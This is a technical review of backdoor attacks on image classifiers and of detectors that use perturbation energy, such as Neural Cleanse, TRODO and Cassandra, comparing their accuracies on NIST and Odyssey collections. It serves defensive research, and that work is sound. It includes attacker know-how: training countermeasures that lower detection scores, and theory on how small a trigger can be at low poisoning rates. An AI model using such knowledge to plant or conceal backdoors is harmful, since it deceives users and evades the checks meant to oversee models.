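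They scored the method with the harmonic mean of the share of triggered images it flags and the share of clean images it lets through, so a perfect score is 1. With the iterated attack, the scores were 0.94 to 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10. On Flower102, the score for the white square trigger was 0.08. The researchers suggest that white flowers make this trigger hard to distinguish from ordinary image content. They also tested networks that classify graphs or spoken commands, where the method scored between 0.80 and 1 with the iterated attack.

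An attacker who knows about the test can change these distances during training. Rajabi and colleagues first trained backdoored CIFAR-10 models on perturbed images to move clean inputs farther from the boundary. With strong perturbations, the scores fell to between 0.42 and 0.85, but accuracy on clean images also fell to 40% or less, which would alert a user.

Their other countermeasure gives triggered training images their true label with a certain probability, so that the network learns a weaker link between the trigger and the target. With a probability of one half, the score for the white square fell from 0.77 to 0.16, but the trigger still worked on 71% of images and clean accuracy stayed at about 80%. This result contradicts their conclusion that the countermeasure makes the attack impractical by reducing its success rate. A backdoor can therefore work without the large distance of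 triggered images that the usual training recipe commonly produces.

### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

The image networks in these experiments are convolutional. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) instead looked for a shared direction in a transformer's activations, the values it computes between its input and its output.

To find the direction that represents the trigger at a given layer, the researchers ran clean and triggered versions of the same images through each model, subtracted the clean activations from the triggered ones and averaged the differences. They removed this direction from the model's weights so that the layers' outputs had no component along it.

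Across 33 models with an original attack success rate of at least 90%, this reduced the average rate from 97.7% to 6.7%. Clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models also classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. The attack success rate remained above 50% in only one model, where the trigger was a picture blended into CIFAR-100 images. Adding the direction to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the target class.

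These experiments show that a single direction largely controls the backdoor inside the model. They don't establish how much an image has to change, because a short step in activation space may require a large perturbation of the input, and a long step may require only a small one. The researchers also needed the trigger to find the direction, so the result does not help a tester who doesn't have the trigger.

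Another experiment in the same study is more relevant to a search without the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues attacked clean images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the perturbation within a limit, in this case an L∞ norm of 8/255. They counted any wrong class as a success. If the backdoor had made its target class the easiest wrong class to reach, many of the perturbed images should have been classified as that class.

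On CIFAR-100, the preference for the target class depended on the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack sent 41% of images to the target class when the trigger was BPP, which subtly reduces the number of colour levels. The share was 8% for a BadNets patch, 0.7% for a TrojanNN patch and 0.2% for a blended picture. Even for the BadNets patch, other classes received similar shares. On CIFAR-10, the preference was more common, in line with earlier results for convolutional networks.

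The researchers suggest that PGD can exploit subtle triggers because they fit within its perturbation limit, while visible patches do not. The activations support this. For BPP, the perturbations that reached the target class changed the last measured layer in almost the same direction as the trigger, with an average cosine of 0.87. For the BadNets patch, the cosine was 0.29. A search for perturbations that are small in L∞ can therefore miss a backdoor whose trigger is small in L1. However, this experiment perturbed each image separately, and a search for one vector that works on many images might favour the backdoor more strongly.

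The same study also ran PGD on triggered images. This returned roughly 20% to 50% of them to their original class, and the perturbations pushed the activations against the backdoor direction. Karayalçin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that triggered images need substantially more PGD steps to change class than clean ones. This agrees with the larger distances that Rajabi and colleagues measured.

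### How strong the trigger has to be

The trigger's size sets the upper limit on universal energy. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate how small an attacker can make the trigger for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The minimum size depends on the share of poisoned images, π, and on whether the model learns new features during training.

Their data form two classes, each a Gaussian cloud of points. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts these points by a distance α in a fixed direction v and gives them the label of the other class. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. The classifier is a single neuron,

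f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and training minimises the squared difference between f and the labels, which are 1 and −1. With β = 0 the model is linear. Otherwise it can also respond to the square of a feature u·x. Seddik and Seddik assume that u has aligned with the trigger during training, and that v is unrelated to the direction that separates the classes.

In the linear model, a share π of the training points is shifted by α along v and carries the target label. When poison is rare, training therefore tilts w along v towards the target class by an amount proportional to πα. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α along v, which changes the output by the product of the tilt and the movement, an amount proportional to πα².

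In the feature-learning model, the squared feature is about α² for poisoned points. Training makes the size of β proportional to πα². A triggered input multiplies β by another α², so the trigger's effect is proportional to πα⁴.

For very rare poison, these products determine the attack success rate. Let s be half the distance between the centres of the two classes, and measure both s and α in standard deviations of the data. The success rate is

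Φ(−s + ((1 + 2s²)/s) × e/(e + 2)), with e = πα², in the linear model,

and

Φ(−s + ((1 + 2s²)/s) × q/(q + 4)), with q = πα⁴, in the feature-learning model.

Φ is the normal distribution function. With s = 1.5, clean accuracy is 93.3% and the success rate cannot exceed about 98.5% in either model, however strong the trigger. The table gives the trigger strength these formulas require for a 90% success rate.

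| Poisoned share π | α, linear model | α, feature-learning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 25.1 | 5.95 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

With 100 times fewer poisoned points, the trigger must be 10 times stronger (the square root of 100) in the linear model but only about 3.2 times stronger (the fourth root) in the other model. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², so the backdoor has almost no effect on it.

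The theory matches the experiments well, but the experiments are close to its assumptions. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Seddik and Seddik measured the mean and covariance of two classes and drew 10,000 training points from Gaussian distributions with the same mean and covariance. The neuron's required trigger strength followed the predicted fourth-root and square-root laws. In a separate comparison, a neural network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger than the same network with frozen features, at every poisoning rate they tried. This supports the direction of the effect in larger models, but not necessarily the exact exponents.

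Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism behind an experimental finding by Souly and colleagues (2025) that poisoning language models takes a nearly constant number of documents even as the training data grow. The formula explains this only partly, because if the number of poisoned examples stays the same while the clean data grow 100-fold, the feature-learning model still needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger.

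### Trigger energy in training and in testing

Seddik and Seddik call πα² the trigger energy. It combines the trigger's strength, α, with how often the trigger appears in the training data, π, and it predicts whether the attacker can plant the backdoor. A tester measures a different quantity on the finished model, perturbation energy, which does not include π.

Both linear models in the table have the same trigger energy, about 6.3, and the same success rate, 90%. Adding the complete trigger takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 25.1 for one model and 251 for the other. An attacker who poisons less data therefore has to use a larger trigger, and a larger trigger sets a weaker limit on universal energy. Feature learning lets the attacker use a smaller trigger, which tightens the limit again.

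Part of the trigger is enough to fool half of the inputs. In the limit of rare poison, the effect of a partial trigger is proportional to its length in the linear model and to the square of its length in the feature-learning model. With s = 1.5, fooling half of the inputs takes about 54% of the trigger in the linear model and 73% in the feature-learning model.

The squared response also makes the trigger harder to find. Adding a tenth of the trigger to clean inputs raises the share assigned to the target class from 6.7% to 11.1% in the linear model, but only to 7.0% in the feature-learning model. Gradients at clean inputs would therefore give search methods little indication of the trigger's direction, even though moving far enough in that direction would fool the model on almost every input.

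## Detecting backdoored models by perturbation energy

A detector has to determine whether a network contains a backdoor, without knowing the trigger. Neural Cleanse looks for perturbations that fool the network on nearly every image and measures how large they have to be. Odyssey's detector fixes the size of the perturbation and counts the errors it causes. *Cassandra* measures both size and errors, and also examines the perturbation's pattern. Reported accuracies reach 98.7%, but results for the same detector on the same models can differ by 16 percentage points between studies.

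### The smallest trigger for each class

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) start from the upper limit described in the previous section, which is that a perturbation no larger than the trigger is enough to reach a backdoor's target class. They assume that an attacker keeps the trigger small to hide it, and that most classes have no backdoor. Reaching the target class should then take a much smaller perturbation than reaching the other classes.

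The method looks for a trigger towards each class in turn. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives a number from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Applied to an image x, it produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 0, the image stays as it was. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces it. For a class t, gradient descent adjusts m and Δ over a set of clean images to minimise

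L = cross-entropy(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to t. The second is the sum of the mask values, so minimizing it keeps the trigger small. Neural Cleanse adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the trigger keeps working on almost all images. The success rate is therefore nearly the same for every class, so dividing by it, as attack difficulty does, would hardly change the ranking.

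The mask's norm can differ from the perturbation energy. For a white 3-by-3 square, ‖m‖₁ is 9 regardless of the pixels it covers, while the L1 norm of the change to the image is 27 on a black corner and 0 on a white one.

Implementations also differ in what they minimise and how long they search. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), which tests backdoor defences on compressed networks, minimises the norm of the mask multiplied by the pattern. Taken literally, this means a black patch adds nothing to the norm, because its pixel values are 0. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents an attack on pretrained vision networks, keeps the norm of the mask but adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, which discourages scattered pixels. It runs 300 steps per class, compared with 1,000 in *Quantization Blindspots*, and stops early if the average confidence in the target class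 reaches 99%. A shorter search can leave a trigger larger than necessary.

### The anomaly index

The search produces one mask norm per class. To judge whether the smallest is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It finds the median of the norms, takes each norm's distance from that median, and then takes the median of these distances. The anomaly index of class t is

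|‖m_t‖₁ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. If a class has a norm below the median and an index above 2, the detector reports a backdoor with that class as the target.

Suppose the norms for ten classes are 9, 48, 50, 52, 53, 55, 56, 58, 60 and 64. The median is 54. The distances from it are 45, 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and their median is 4. The class with norm 9 has an index of 45/(1.4826 × 4), or about 7.6, so the detector flags it. The next smallest norm, 48, has an index of 1.0.

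The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier distorts both. Here the class with norm 9 lies only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. In a network with five classes, such as those in NIST-Round0, no value can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would never flag anything.

Zhang and colleagues use the same threshold in *Cassandra* and state that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. But the 95% is how often a normal value stays within the threshold, and it applies to one class at a time. About 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the norms were independent, at least one such value would appear in 21% of clean networks with ten classes and 63% of those with 43 classes.

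*Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) provides similar but weaker evidence. Neural Cleanse flagged none of its 50 clean ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but flagged three of 15 clean networks trained on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign.

The index also becomes unstable when all the norms are similar. If five classes have norms of 49.0, 49.9, 50.0, 50.0 and 50.1, the MAD is 0.1 and the first class has an index of 6.7, although its trigger is only 2% smaller than the median. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), a study of backdoors in spiking neural networks, reports that its attack often produces masks of nearly equal size, so it sets a minimum deviation of 5% of the median. In this example, that minimum reduces the index to less than 0.5.

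### Starting from a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse starts each search from a random mask and pattern. Xu and colleagues show an example in which the pattern hardly changed from its starting point. They also suspect that the search sometimes finds a typical feature of a class, such as an aeroplane's wings, instead of the trigger.

Their own method, USB, starts by computing a targeted universal perturbation for each class, using DeepFool steps on 300 images as in the image-by-image algorithm described earlier. Up to 500 steps of gradient descent then turn the perturbation into a mask and a pattern. The loss is similar to Neural Cleanse's, with an extra term that favors altered images similar to the originals. For one backdoored network, the optimized result had an L1 norm of 4.49 for the backdoor's target class and an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

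The table shows how many backdoored networks each method detected. TABOR is a variant of Neural Cleanse that adds penalties on the trigger's shape.

| Backdoored networks | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | USB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, patches (100) | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, patches (100) | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, patches (45) | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| GTSRB, patches (30) | 30 | 30 | 25 |
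| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, latent backdoor (15) | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16, trigger varies with the image (15) | 0 | 0 | 15 |

USB had only a small advantage on ordinary patches, and it did worse on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse result to USB's use of 300 images, about seven per class on GTSRB. Neural Cleanse and TABOR used the entire training set. USB's clearest gain was on triggers that change with the image, which the next section discusses.

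The universal starting point did not generally lead to smaller triggers. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks, the average norm of the reconstructed triggers was 8.7 to 8.9 for Neural Cleanse and 9.8 to 12.0 for USB. Xu and colleagues found smaller triggers with USB on GTSRB, but it detected fewer backdoors there. A detector needs a clear gap in trigger size between the target class and the other classes, which finding the smallest possible trigger for the target class does not guarantee.

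### Errors at a fixed energy

Edraki and colleagues turned the shared-direction experiment into a detection rule. They compute the vector from 40 images per class and call a network backdoored if the vector makes it misclassify more than half of the remaining validation images. The vector's L2 length is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for the two greyscale datasets.

The rule was 98.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 models in Odyssey, 86.4% on MNIST and 85.3% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, the detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean models. On Fashion-MNIST, it flagged no clean models but missed more than a quarter of the backdoored ones. A different length or threshold might therefore suit each collection better.

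The experiments also included Neural Cleanse and two methods, MNTD and ULP, that train a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. MNTD trains its classifier on the models' outputs, and ULP learns a set of test images along with its classifier.

| Collection | Odyssey's detector | Neural Cleanse | MNTD | ULP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odyssey, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 66.8% | 92.5% | 68.6% |
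| NIST-Round0 | 85.0% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 62.5% |
| NIST-Round1 | 83.4% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| NIST-Round2 | 73.0% | 57.1% | 49.0% | 54.0% |

Odyssey's detector does not train a classifier, but choosing its length setting still requires models already known to be clean or backdoored. The rule separates clean from backdoored CIFAR-10 models only within a limited range of lengths, as the previous section described.

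Accuracy remained at 96.9% when the triggers were colour filters, but fell to 84.6% for models trained with noise. On NIST-Round3, whose models were adversarially trained, it was only 61.1%. Edraki and colleagues also had just five images per class there to find the shared direction, so either the adversarial training or the small number of images could have contributed to the drop.

### Comparing two perturbations

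Two perturbations that exploit the same backdoor should affect the network in the same way, whatever their size. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, base their TrojanNet detector on this idea. For each class k, it works as follows:

1. Compute one mask and pattern that change the predicted class of all available images outside k but leave images of class k unchanged.
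2. For each image outside k, compute a separate mask and pattern that send this image to k.
3. Apply both to the image and record the activations in the layer before the final scores.
4. Compute the cosine between the two sets of activations. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

Both searches penalise large masks. If k is the target of a backdoor, the trigger solves both with a small mask, so the activations should be similar. In a clean network, there is little reason to expect a perturbation made for one image to resemble one made for all of them. The detector flags a class if the median cosine similarity over the images exceeds a threshold.

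With a threshold of 0.7, the method recognised 82 of 85 backdoored networks and 84 of 85 clean ones in tests on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a nine-class version of ImageNet. It needed only five images per class, or two for GTSRB. Its accuracy depends on the threshold, and for thresholds from 0.54 to 0.896 the researchers claim only that it recognises more than 76.5% of backdoored networks and more than 82% of clean ones.

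Weak backdoors are harder to find. The probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one was 0.99 when the trigger worked on 99% of images and 0.82 when it worked on 30%.

Neural Cleanse correctly classified only 48 of the 85 backdoored networks and 54 of the 85 clean ones. It flagged 18 of 40 clean CIFAR-10 networks as backdoored, but none of 65 in tests by Xu and colleagues, which gave it the whole training set. If it had only a few images per class here, that could explain the difference, because a mask fitted to so few images can rely on features peculiar to them.

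Wang, Zhang and colleagues also present a version that needs no real images. It alters random noise to activate the network's neurons as strongly as possible, then checks whether one class's score rises far more than the others'. The probability measure was again 0.99, but the test used only ten backdoored and ten clean networks per dataset.

### Images that belong to no class

A network that classifies animals and vehicles has to assign a picture of static to one of its classes, but it should not be confident in that choice. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari et al., 2024) argues that a backdoor creates "blind spots", regions where the network is confident about images unlike its training data. The paper's detector, TRODO, measures how easily a small perturbation can push an unfamiliar image into such a region.

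TRODO heavily distorts clean images so that they no longer show any of the classes but still share some visual features with those classes. If no clean training images are available, it distorts images from Tiny ImageNet instead. It records the network's highest softmax probability for each distorted image, then uses ten steps of projected gradient descent to change the image, within a fixed L2 limit, and raise that probability. The average increase is the network's score, and a high score indicates a backdoor.

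The L2 limit is the smallest perturbation size that raises the average highest probability on a clean reference network to 0.5. The detection threshold also comes from that network's scores, through a statistical test at the 95% level. TRODO therefore fixes the energy, like Odyssey's detector, but measures confidence instead of errors. It does not search for a target class.

A theorem in the same paper supports the approach for linear networks and simplified two-layer networks. It shows that average sensitivity to small perturbations grows at least in proportion to the product of the trigger's norm and the ratio of poisoned to clean training data. Nearly the same product determines how far poisoning tilts the weights in Seddik and Seddik's linear model.

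The researchers tested TRODO on ResNet-18 networks for five datasets and eight kinds of attack, with 160 clean and 160 backdoored networks for each dataset and type of relabelling. Its average accuracy was 90.7% when all triggered images were assigned to one class and 87.5% when each class had its own target. Without training images, both figures were about 79%. With training images, average accuracy on adversarially trained networks fell only to 87.3% and 86.1%, respectively.

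The setting of 0.5 was the best of the seven tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100. It may suit these collections particularly well, so accuracy could be lower on networks that weren't used to choose it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.0% at 0.5, but 79.7% at 0.3 and 81.0% at 0.6.

In this comparison, Neural Cleanse scored 55.0% for backdoors with one target and 23.1% for those with many. It is unlikely to detect the second type because no single class has an unusually small trigger. But a detector that missed every backdoor and passed every clean network would still score 50%, so to score 23.1%, Neural Cleanse must have flagged more than half of the clean networks. That is hard to reconcile with its results elsewhere. Mirzaei and colleagues may have calculated accuracy differently or used settings that did not suit the method, so their figure is weak evidence of how badly it performs.

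### How *Cassandra* works

*Cassandra* trains a classifier to recognise backdoored networks from their universal perturbations. In the 2020 version, the detector examines a network in four steps:

1. Divide the clean images into ten batches. For each batch, compute one universal perturbation under an L∞ limit and another under an L2 limit. The search uses DeepFool steps and aims to fool the network on 80% of the images.
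2. Convert each perturbation to greyscale and find the 50-by-50-pixel window with the largest L1 norm. A small network turns this window into 256 numbers.
3. Feed the whole perturbation to MobileNetV3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and take the 1,280 numbers from its last layer before the output. Add the attack difficulty γ as one more number.
4. Join the 1,537 numbers for the L∞ perturbation to the 1,537 for the L2 perturbation. A single layer converts them into the probability of a backdoor, and the detector averages this probability over the ten batches.

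The researchers use the window because triggers are often small patches, so they expect a backdoored network's perturbation to concentrate its energy in one place. The MobileNetV3 features describe the perturbation's overall pattern, which looks different for clean and backdoored networks in their examples.

In the 2021 journal version, Zhang and colleagues drop the window. They train one classifier on the L∞ perturbations and another on the L2 perturbations, then average their probabilities. They use 500 clean images per network, and also add a data-free variant that computes universal perturbations with Fast Feature Fool, which needs no images.

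### *Cassandra*'s accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested the 2020 version on their own MNIST networks, called Triggered MNIST, and on the first two NIST collections. NIST-Round0 has 200 networks and NIST-Round1 has 1,000, half of them backdoored. The NIST networks all classify artificial traffic signs placed on photographs of roads. They trained on four fifths of each collection and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set.

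| Detector | Triggered MNIST | NIST-Round0 | NIST-Round1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cassandra* | 94.4% | 92.5% | 92.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | 76.6% | 67.5% | 74.0% |

*Cassandra* came first on NIST's public ranking for Round0 on 10 June 2020. On networks that NIST had kept secret, it found 96% of the backdoors, and 99% of the networks it flagged were backdoored. On Triggered MNIST, it was 90.0% to 91.7% accurate when trained on networks with one type of trigger and tested on networks with another, so it had not just memorised the trigger.

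The 2021 version beat earlier methods on five of six collections and roughly matched them on the sixth, Odyssey's CIFAR-10 models. The data-free variant beat the earlier methods on four.

About half of the networks in the NIST and Odyssey collections have a backdoor, as do two thirds of those in Triggered MNIST. The results therefore overstate how useful detection would be where backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 networks have a backdoor, and a detector correctly classifies 92.5% of the backdoored networks and 92.5% of the clean ones. It would find about nine of the backdoored networks but also flag about 74 clean ones, so only about one in nine flagged networks would have a backdoor.

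### How much of the result comes from energy

To see what each component contributes, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of the classifier with and without γ. These are the accuracies for NIST-Round0:

| Perturbations | Without γ | With γ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One L∞ perturbation from all images | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| L∞ perturbations from ten batches | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| L∞ and L2 perturbations from ten batches | 85.0% | 92.5% |

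Adding γ raised accuracy by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. A gain of 7.5 points means 15 more networks classified correctly out of 200, or three more in a single test group of 40. The patterns already gave 85.0% accuracy without γ, so they contained much of the useful information. The classifier could also have learned something about energy from the patterns, since stronger perturbations look different from weaker ones.

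The table has no row for γ alone. The closest substitute is *Cassandra*'s second stage, which looks for the target class. It computes a perturbation towards each class with the fast gradient sign method, calculates γ for each, and applies the anomaly index with a threshold of 2. (Earlier sections describe the confusion over how it counts successes.) The researchers ran this stage on all the networks, on those the first stage flagged, and on those known to be backdoored.

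| Second stage applied to | Triggered MNIST | NIST-Round0 | NIST-Round1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every network | 76.1% | 72.5% | 70.0% |
| Networks flagged by the first stage | 90.0% | 94.7% | 88.1% |
| Networks known to be backdoored | 95.0% | 98.8% | 91.7% |

The first row is very close to Neural Cleanse's accuracy in the earlier comparison (76.6%, 67.5% and 74.0%). The tasks differ, because the second stage also has to name the right class. But γ shows no clear advantage when it is used with the same fixed rule as Neural Cleanse. *Cassandra*'s lead of 18 to 25 points seems to come largely from the perturbation patterns and from training on hundreds of labelled networks, which Neural Cleanse does not do.

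Training a detector does not guarantee that it will work well, as the results for MNTD and ULP on the NIST collections show. But a fairer test of *Cassandra*'s features would give Neural Cleanse the same advantage, by training a classifier on its reconstructed triggers or at least tuning its threshold on the same networks. Zhang and colleagues say Neural Cleanse did worse partly because a good threshold is hard to find.

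The accuracy in the last row may include clean networks, for which the right answer is "no target". If it does, knowing which networks are backdoored is enough to get half of the answers right, and 91.7% on NIST-Round1 means that the method identified the right class for about 83% of the backdoored networks.

The researchers argue that γ identifies the target class where the L1 norm alone fails. The fast gradient sign method shifts every pixel value by the same amount, so with one step size for all classes, the L1 norms are nearly equal and unlikely to distinguish the target. The differences in γ come from the success rate. This comparison therefore does not show that γ is better than the mask norms in Neural Cleanse, which can vary a great deal between classes.

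The 2021 paper offers some direct evidence for γ. In a handful of Odyssey models, neither the fooling rate nor the L1 norm separated clean from backdoored networks, but γ did after a few iterations of the search. Across all of NIST-Round1, however, the two groups overlap considerably in a plot of norm against fooling rate.

A trained detector's accuracy also depends on which networks it was trained on. When Zhang and colleagues tested *Cassandra* on architectures missing from its training set, its average accuracy fell by 13% on NIST-Round0, 6.4% on NIST-Round1, and 9.0% to 14.7% on the three parts of Odyssey. This seriously limits its use on new architectures, because building another training set means training hundreds of clean and backdoored networks.

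### Different scores on the same networks

Several groups have used the NIST collections, so their results can be roughly compared. The table adds K-Arm, a later method that also reconstructs triggers but uses most of its computation on the most suspicious classes.

| Detector and source of the figures | Round0 | Round1 | Round2 | Round3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cassandra* (Zhang and colleagues) | 92.5% | 92.0% | – | – |
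| K-Arm (Mirzaei and colleagues) | 91.3% | 90.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| TRODO (Mirzaei and colleagues) | 86.2% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Odyssey's detector (Edraki and colleagues) | 85.0% | 83.4% | 73.0% | 61.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (Mirzaei and colleagues) | 75.1% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.5% | 74.0% | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse (Edraki and colleagues) | 65.0% | 57.7% | 57.1% | – |

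Neural Cleanse scores 57.7% on Round1 in one study and 74.0% in another. Its result depends on the number of images, the length of the search and the threshold, and each group that used it was presenting a competing method. A ten-point improvement over Neural Cleanse may therefore reflect the settings as much as the new detector.

K-Arm does not train on labelled networks, yet it comes within about two points of *Cassandra* on the first two rounds. This suggests that reconstructing triggers is not inherently worse than classifying universal perturbations.

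The later rounds are harder for every method. Round2 networks have 5 to 25 classes instead of 5, and Round3 adds adversarial training. On Round11, TRODO's accuracy was only 61.3%, against 51.3% for the one other method that Mirzaei and colleagues could run.

### Data and running time

The detectors differ greatly in what a user must supply. The times below are for five-class networks from the NIST collections, but were measured on different hardware.

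| Detector | Clean images | Other networks needed | Time per network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Cleanse | up to the whole training set | none | 574 to 1,432 s |
| TrojanNet detector | 2 to 5 per class | some, to set the threshold | not reported |
| Odyssey's detector | 40 per class, plus a test set | some, to choose the length | not reported |
| *Cassandra* | 500 | hundreds, labelled | 300 to 560 s |
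| *Cassandra*, data-free | none | hundreds, labelled | 216 s |
| TRODO | a few, or none | one clean reference network | 152 to 194 s |

The number of classes affects running time more than is apparent from these times. Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each class, while the work in *Cassandra*'s first stage and in TRODO doesn't grow with the number of classes. On Rounds 2 to 4, Neural Cleanse took more than five and a half hours per network, and TRODO took about two minutes.

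USB also searches every class. On a network for ten ImageNet classes, Xu and colleagues measured about four and a half minutes per class for USB and about 24 minutes for Neural Cleanse, so a full check would take roughly 45 minutes with USB and four hours with Neural Cleanse. They propose saving time by reusing a universal perturbation for networks with similar architectures, but a perturbation computed on one network cannot reflect a backdoor that exists only in another.

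The times *Cassandra* reports do not include preparing its training set. Computing the perturbations and training the detector for NIST-Round1 took about 12 hours on a server with six graphics cards, not counting the time someone else had spent training the 1,000 networks.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents DF-BScanner, a detector that computes statistics from a network's weights and checks them for traces of a backdoor, without measuring any perturbations. It uses a collection of backdoored models beforehand to choose the statistics, but needs no images when it examines a new network.

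### Tests on pretrained models in 2026

Many developers now adapt a large pretrained network to their task, which gives an attacker another place to plant a backdoor. Recent tests of Neural Cleanse on such models are discouraging, though they do not all support the same conclusion.

*BadBone* (2026) plants backdoors in pretrained networks that users adapt by adding a learned pattern to every input image. The paper tests Neural Cleanse on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models and concludes that this defense does not stop the attack. For a targeted backdoor in a large pretrained ResNet-50, the anomaly index was 1.03, well below the threshold of 2. Because the attack's own designers ran the test on only a few models, it shows that such a backdoor can evade Neural Cleanse but does not establish a general detection rate.

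*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after users have adapted it by learning the wording of its text prompts. Neural Cleanse found triggers that worked on more than 99% of images for both clean and backdoored classes, so *CLIP-Inspector* concludes that the triggers' success rate does not distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. This is to be expected, because Neural Cleanse adjusts its penalty until the trigger works, and it is why the method compares the triggers' sizes instead.

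In the same experiment, the average mask for the target class was about 13,200 to 19,600 units smaller than for other classes across models with four kinds of backdoor. The corresponding gap in clean models was about 7,500. Mask size therefore still provides some information about the backdoor in these models, but the large gap in clean models makes it hard to set a threshold. The averages also don't show how many individual models Neural Cleanse would classify correctly.

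## Where perturbation energy misleads about backdoors

A detector that measures perturbation energy can flag a clean model because ordinary training left patterns that make it easy to fool. It can also miss a backdoored model if the attacker chose a trigger that leaves the model needing as much energy to fool as a clean one.

### Low energy without a backdoor

Some clean networks respond to a small patch as if someone had planted it as a trigger. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such patches natural backdoors. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made a normally trained VGG-16 network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. For comparison, they show a planted trigger of about 48 by 48 pixels from a backdoored ImageNet network.

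On a colour image, the natural patch has an L1 norm of at most 22 × 22 × 3 = 1,452, and the planted trigger has one of at most 6,912. Noise that shifts every value by 10/255, the usual limit for universal perturbations, has an L1 norm of about 5,900. Fooling the clean network here takes about a fifth of the trigger's energy, but the energy argument holds only if it takes more energy than the trigger has. A perturbation with less energy than the trigger might also fool the backdoored network, but a tester could not count on that.

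Tao and colleagues searched 56 networks from the internet for natural backdoors: 40 for images, 14 for text and two for analysing program code. Their search resembles Neural Cleanse but allows several kinds of change to the input. For images, they accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the planted trigger it imitated. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. The table gives success rates averaged over 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, using the best result for each.

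| Kind of trigger | Change to the image | Success on clean networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | one small area, always the same | 88.3% |
| Dynamic patch | a small area that moves and changes with the image | 83.6% |
| Input-aware | a limited number of pixels, chosen for each image | 57.7% |
| Composite | half of another picture | 99.95% |
| Blend | a faint picture or pattern over the whole image | 86.4% |
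| Sinusoidal signal | faint stripes over the whole image | 68.7% |
| Colour filter | a change of tone | 68.0% |
| Warping | a slight distortion of shapes | 31.5% |

The composite result is the least surprising, because replacing half of a picture may well change what a person sees in it too. The patch result matters most for energy detectors, because they look for small patches. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors in the downloaded networks, and the best of three existing scanners found 65, all of them patches. These are all false alarms if the scan is meant to detect tampering.

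The training data seem to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues built four triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five other networks with different architectures. Most still sent more than 70% of images to the intended class. The sea lion perturbations described earlier almost never produced their target class on another network, but each was built from one network and had to reach one class out of a thousand. Tao and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same superficial features, which a trigger can supply.

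### Whether a natural backdoor differs from a planted one

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by what it does, regardless of how it arose. The model must be accurate on clean inputs, one fixed transformation must send most inputs of the attacked class or classes to the target class, and a person must still recognise the original class. A natural backdoor is as useful to an attacker as a planted one, and the attacker only has to find it.

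Their experiments nevertheless point to a difference inside the network between natural and planted backdoors. A detection method called STRIP mixes an image with others and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which it tends to do when the image contains a planted trigger. With natural patch triggers, STRIP missed at least 20% of triggered images on 17 of 20 ImageNet networks. The researchers explain that natural triggers consist of features the network uses anyway, so the features of the other images compete with them. This fits Rajabi and colleagues' finding that images with a planted trigger usually lie far beyond the boundary. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, also did little against natural backdoors, presumably because clean images activate the neurons involved.

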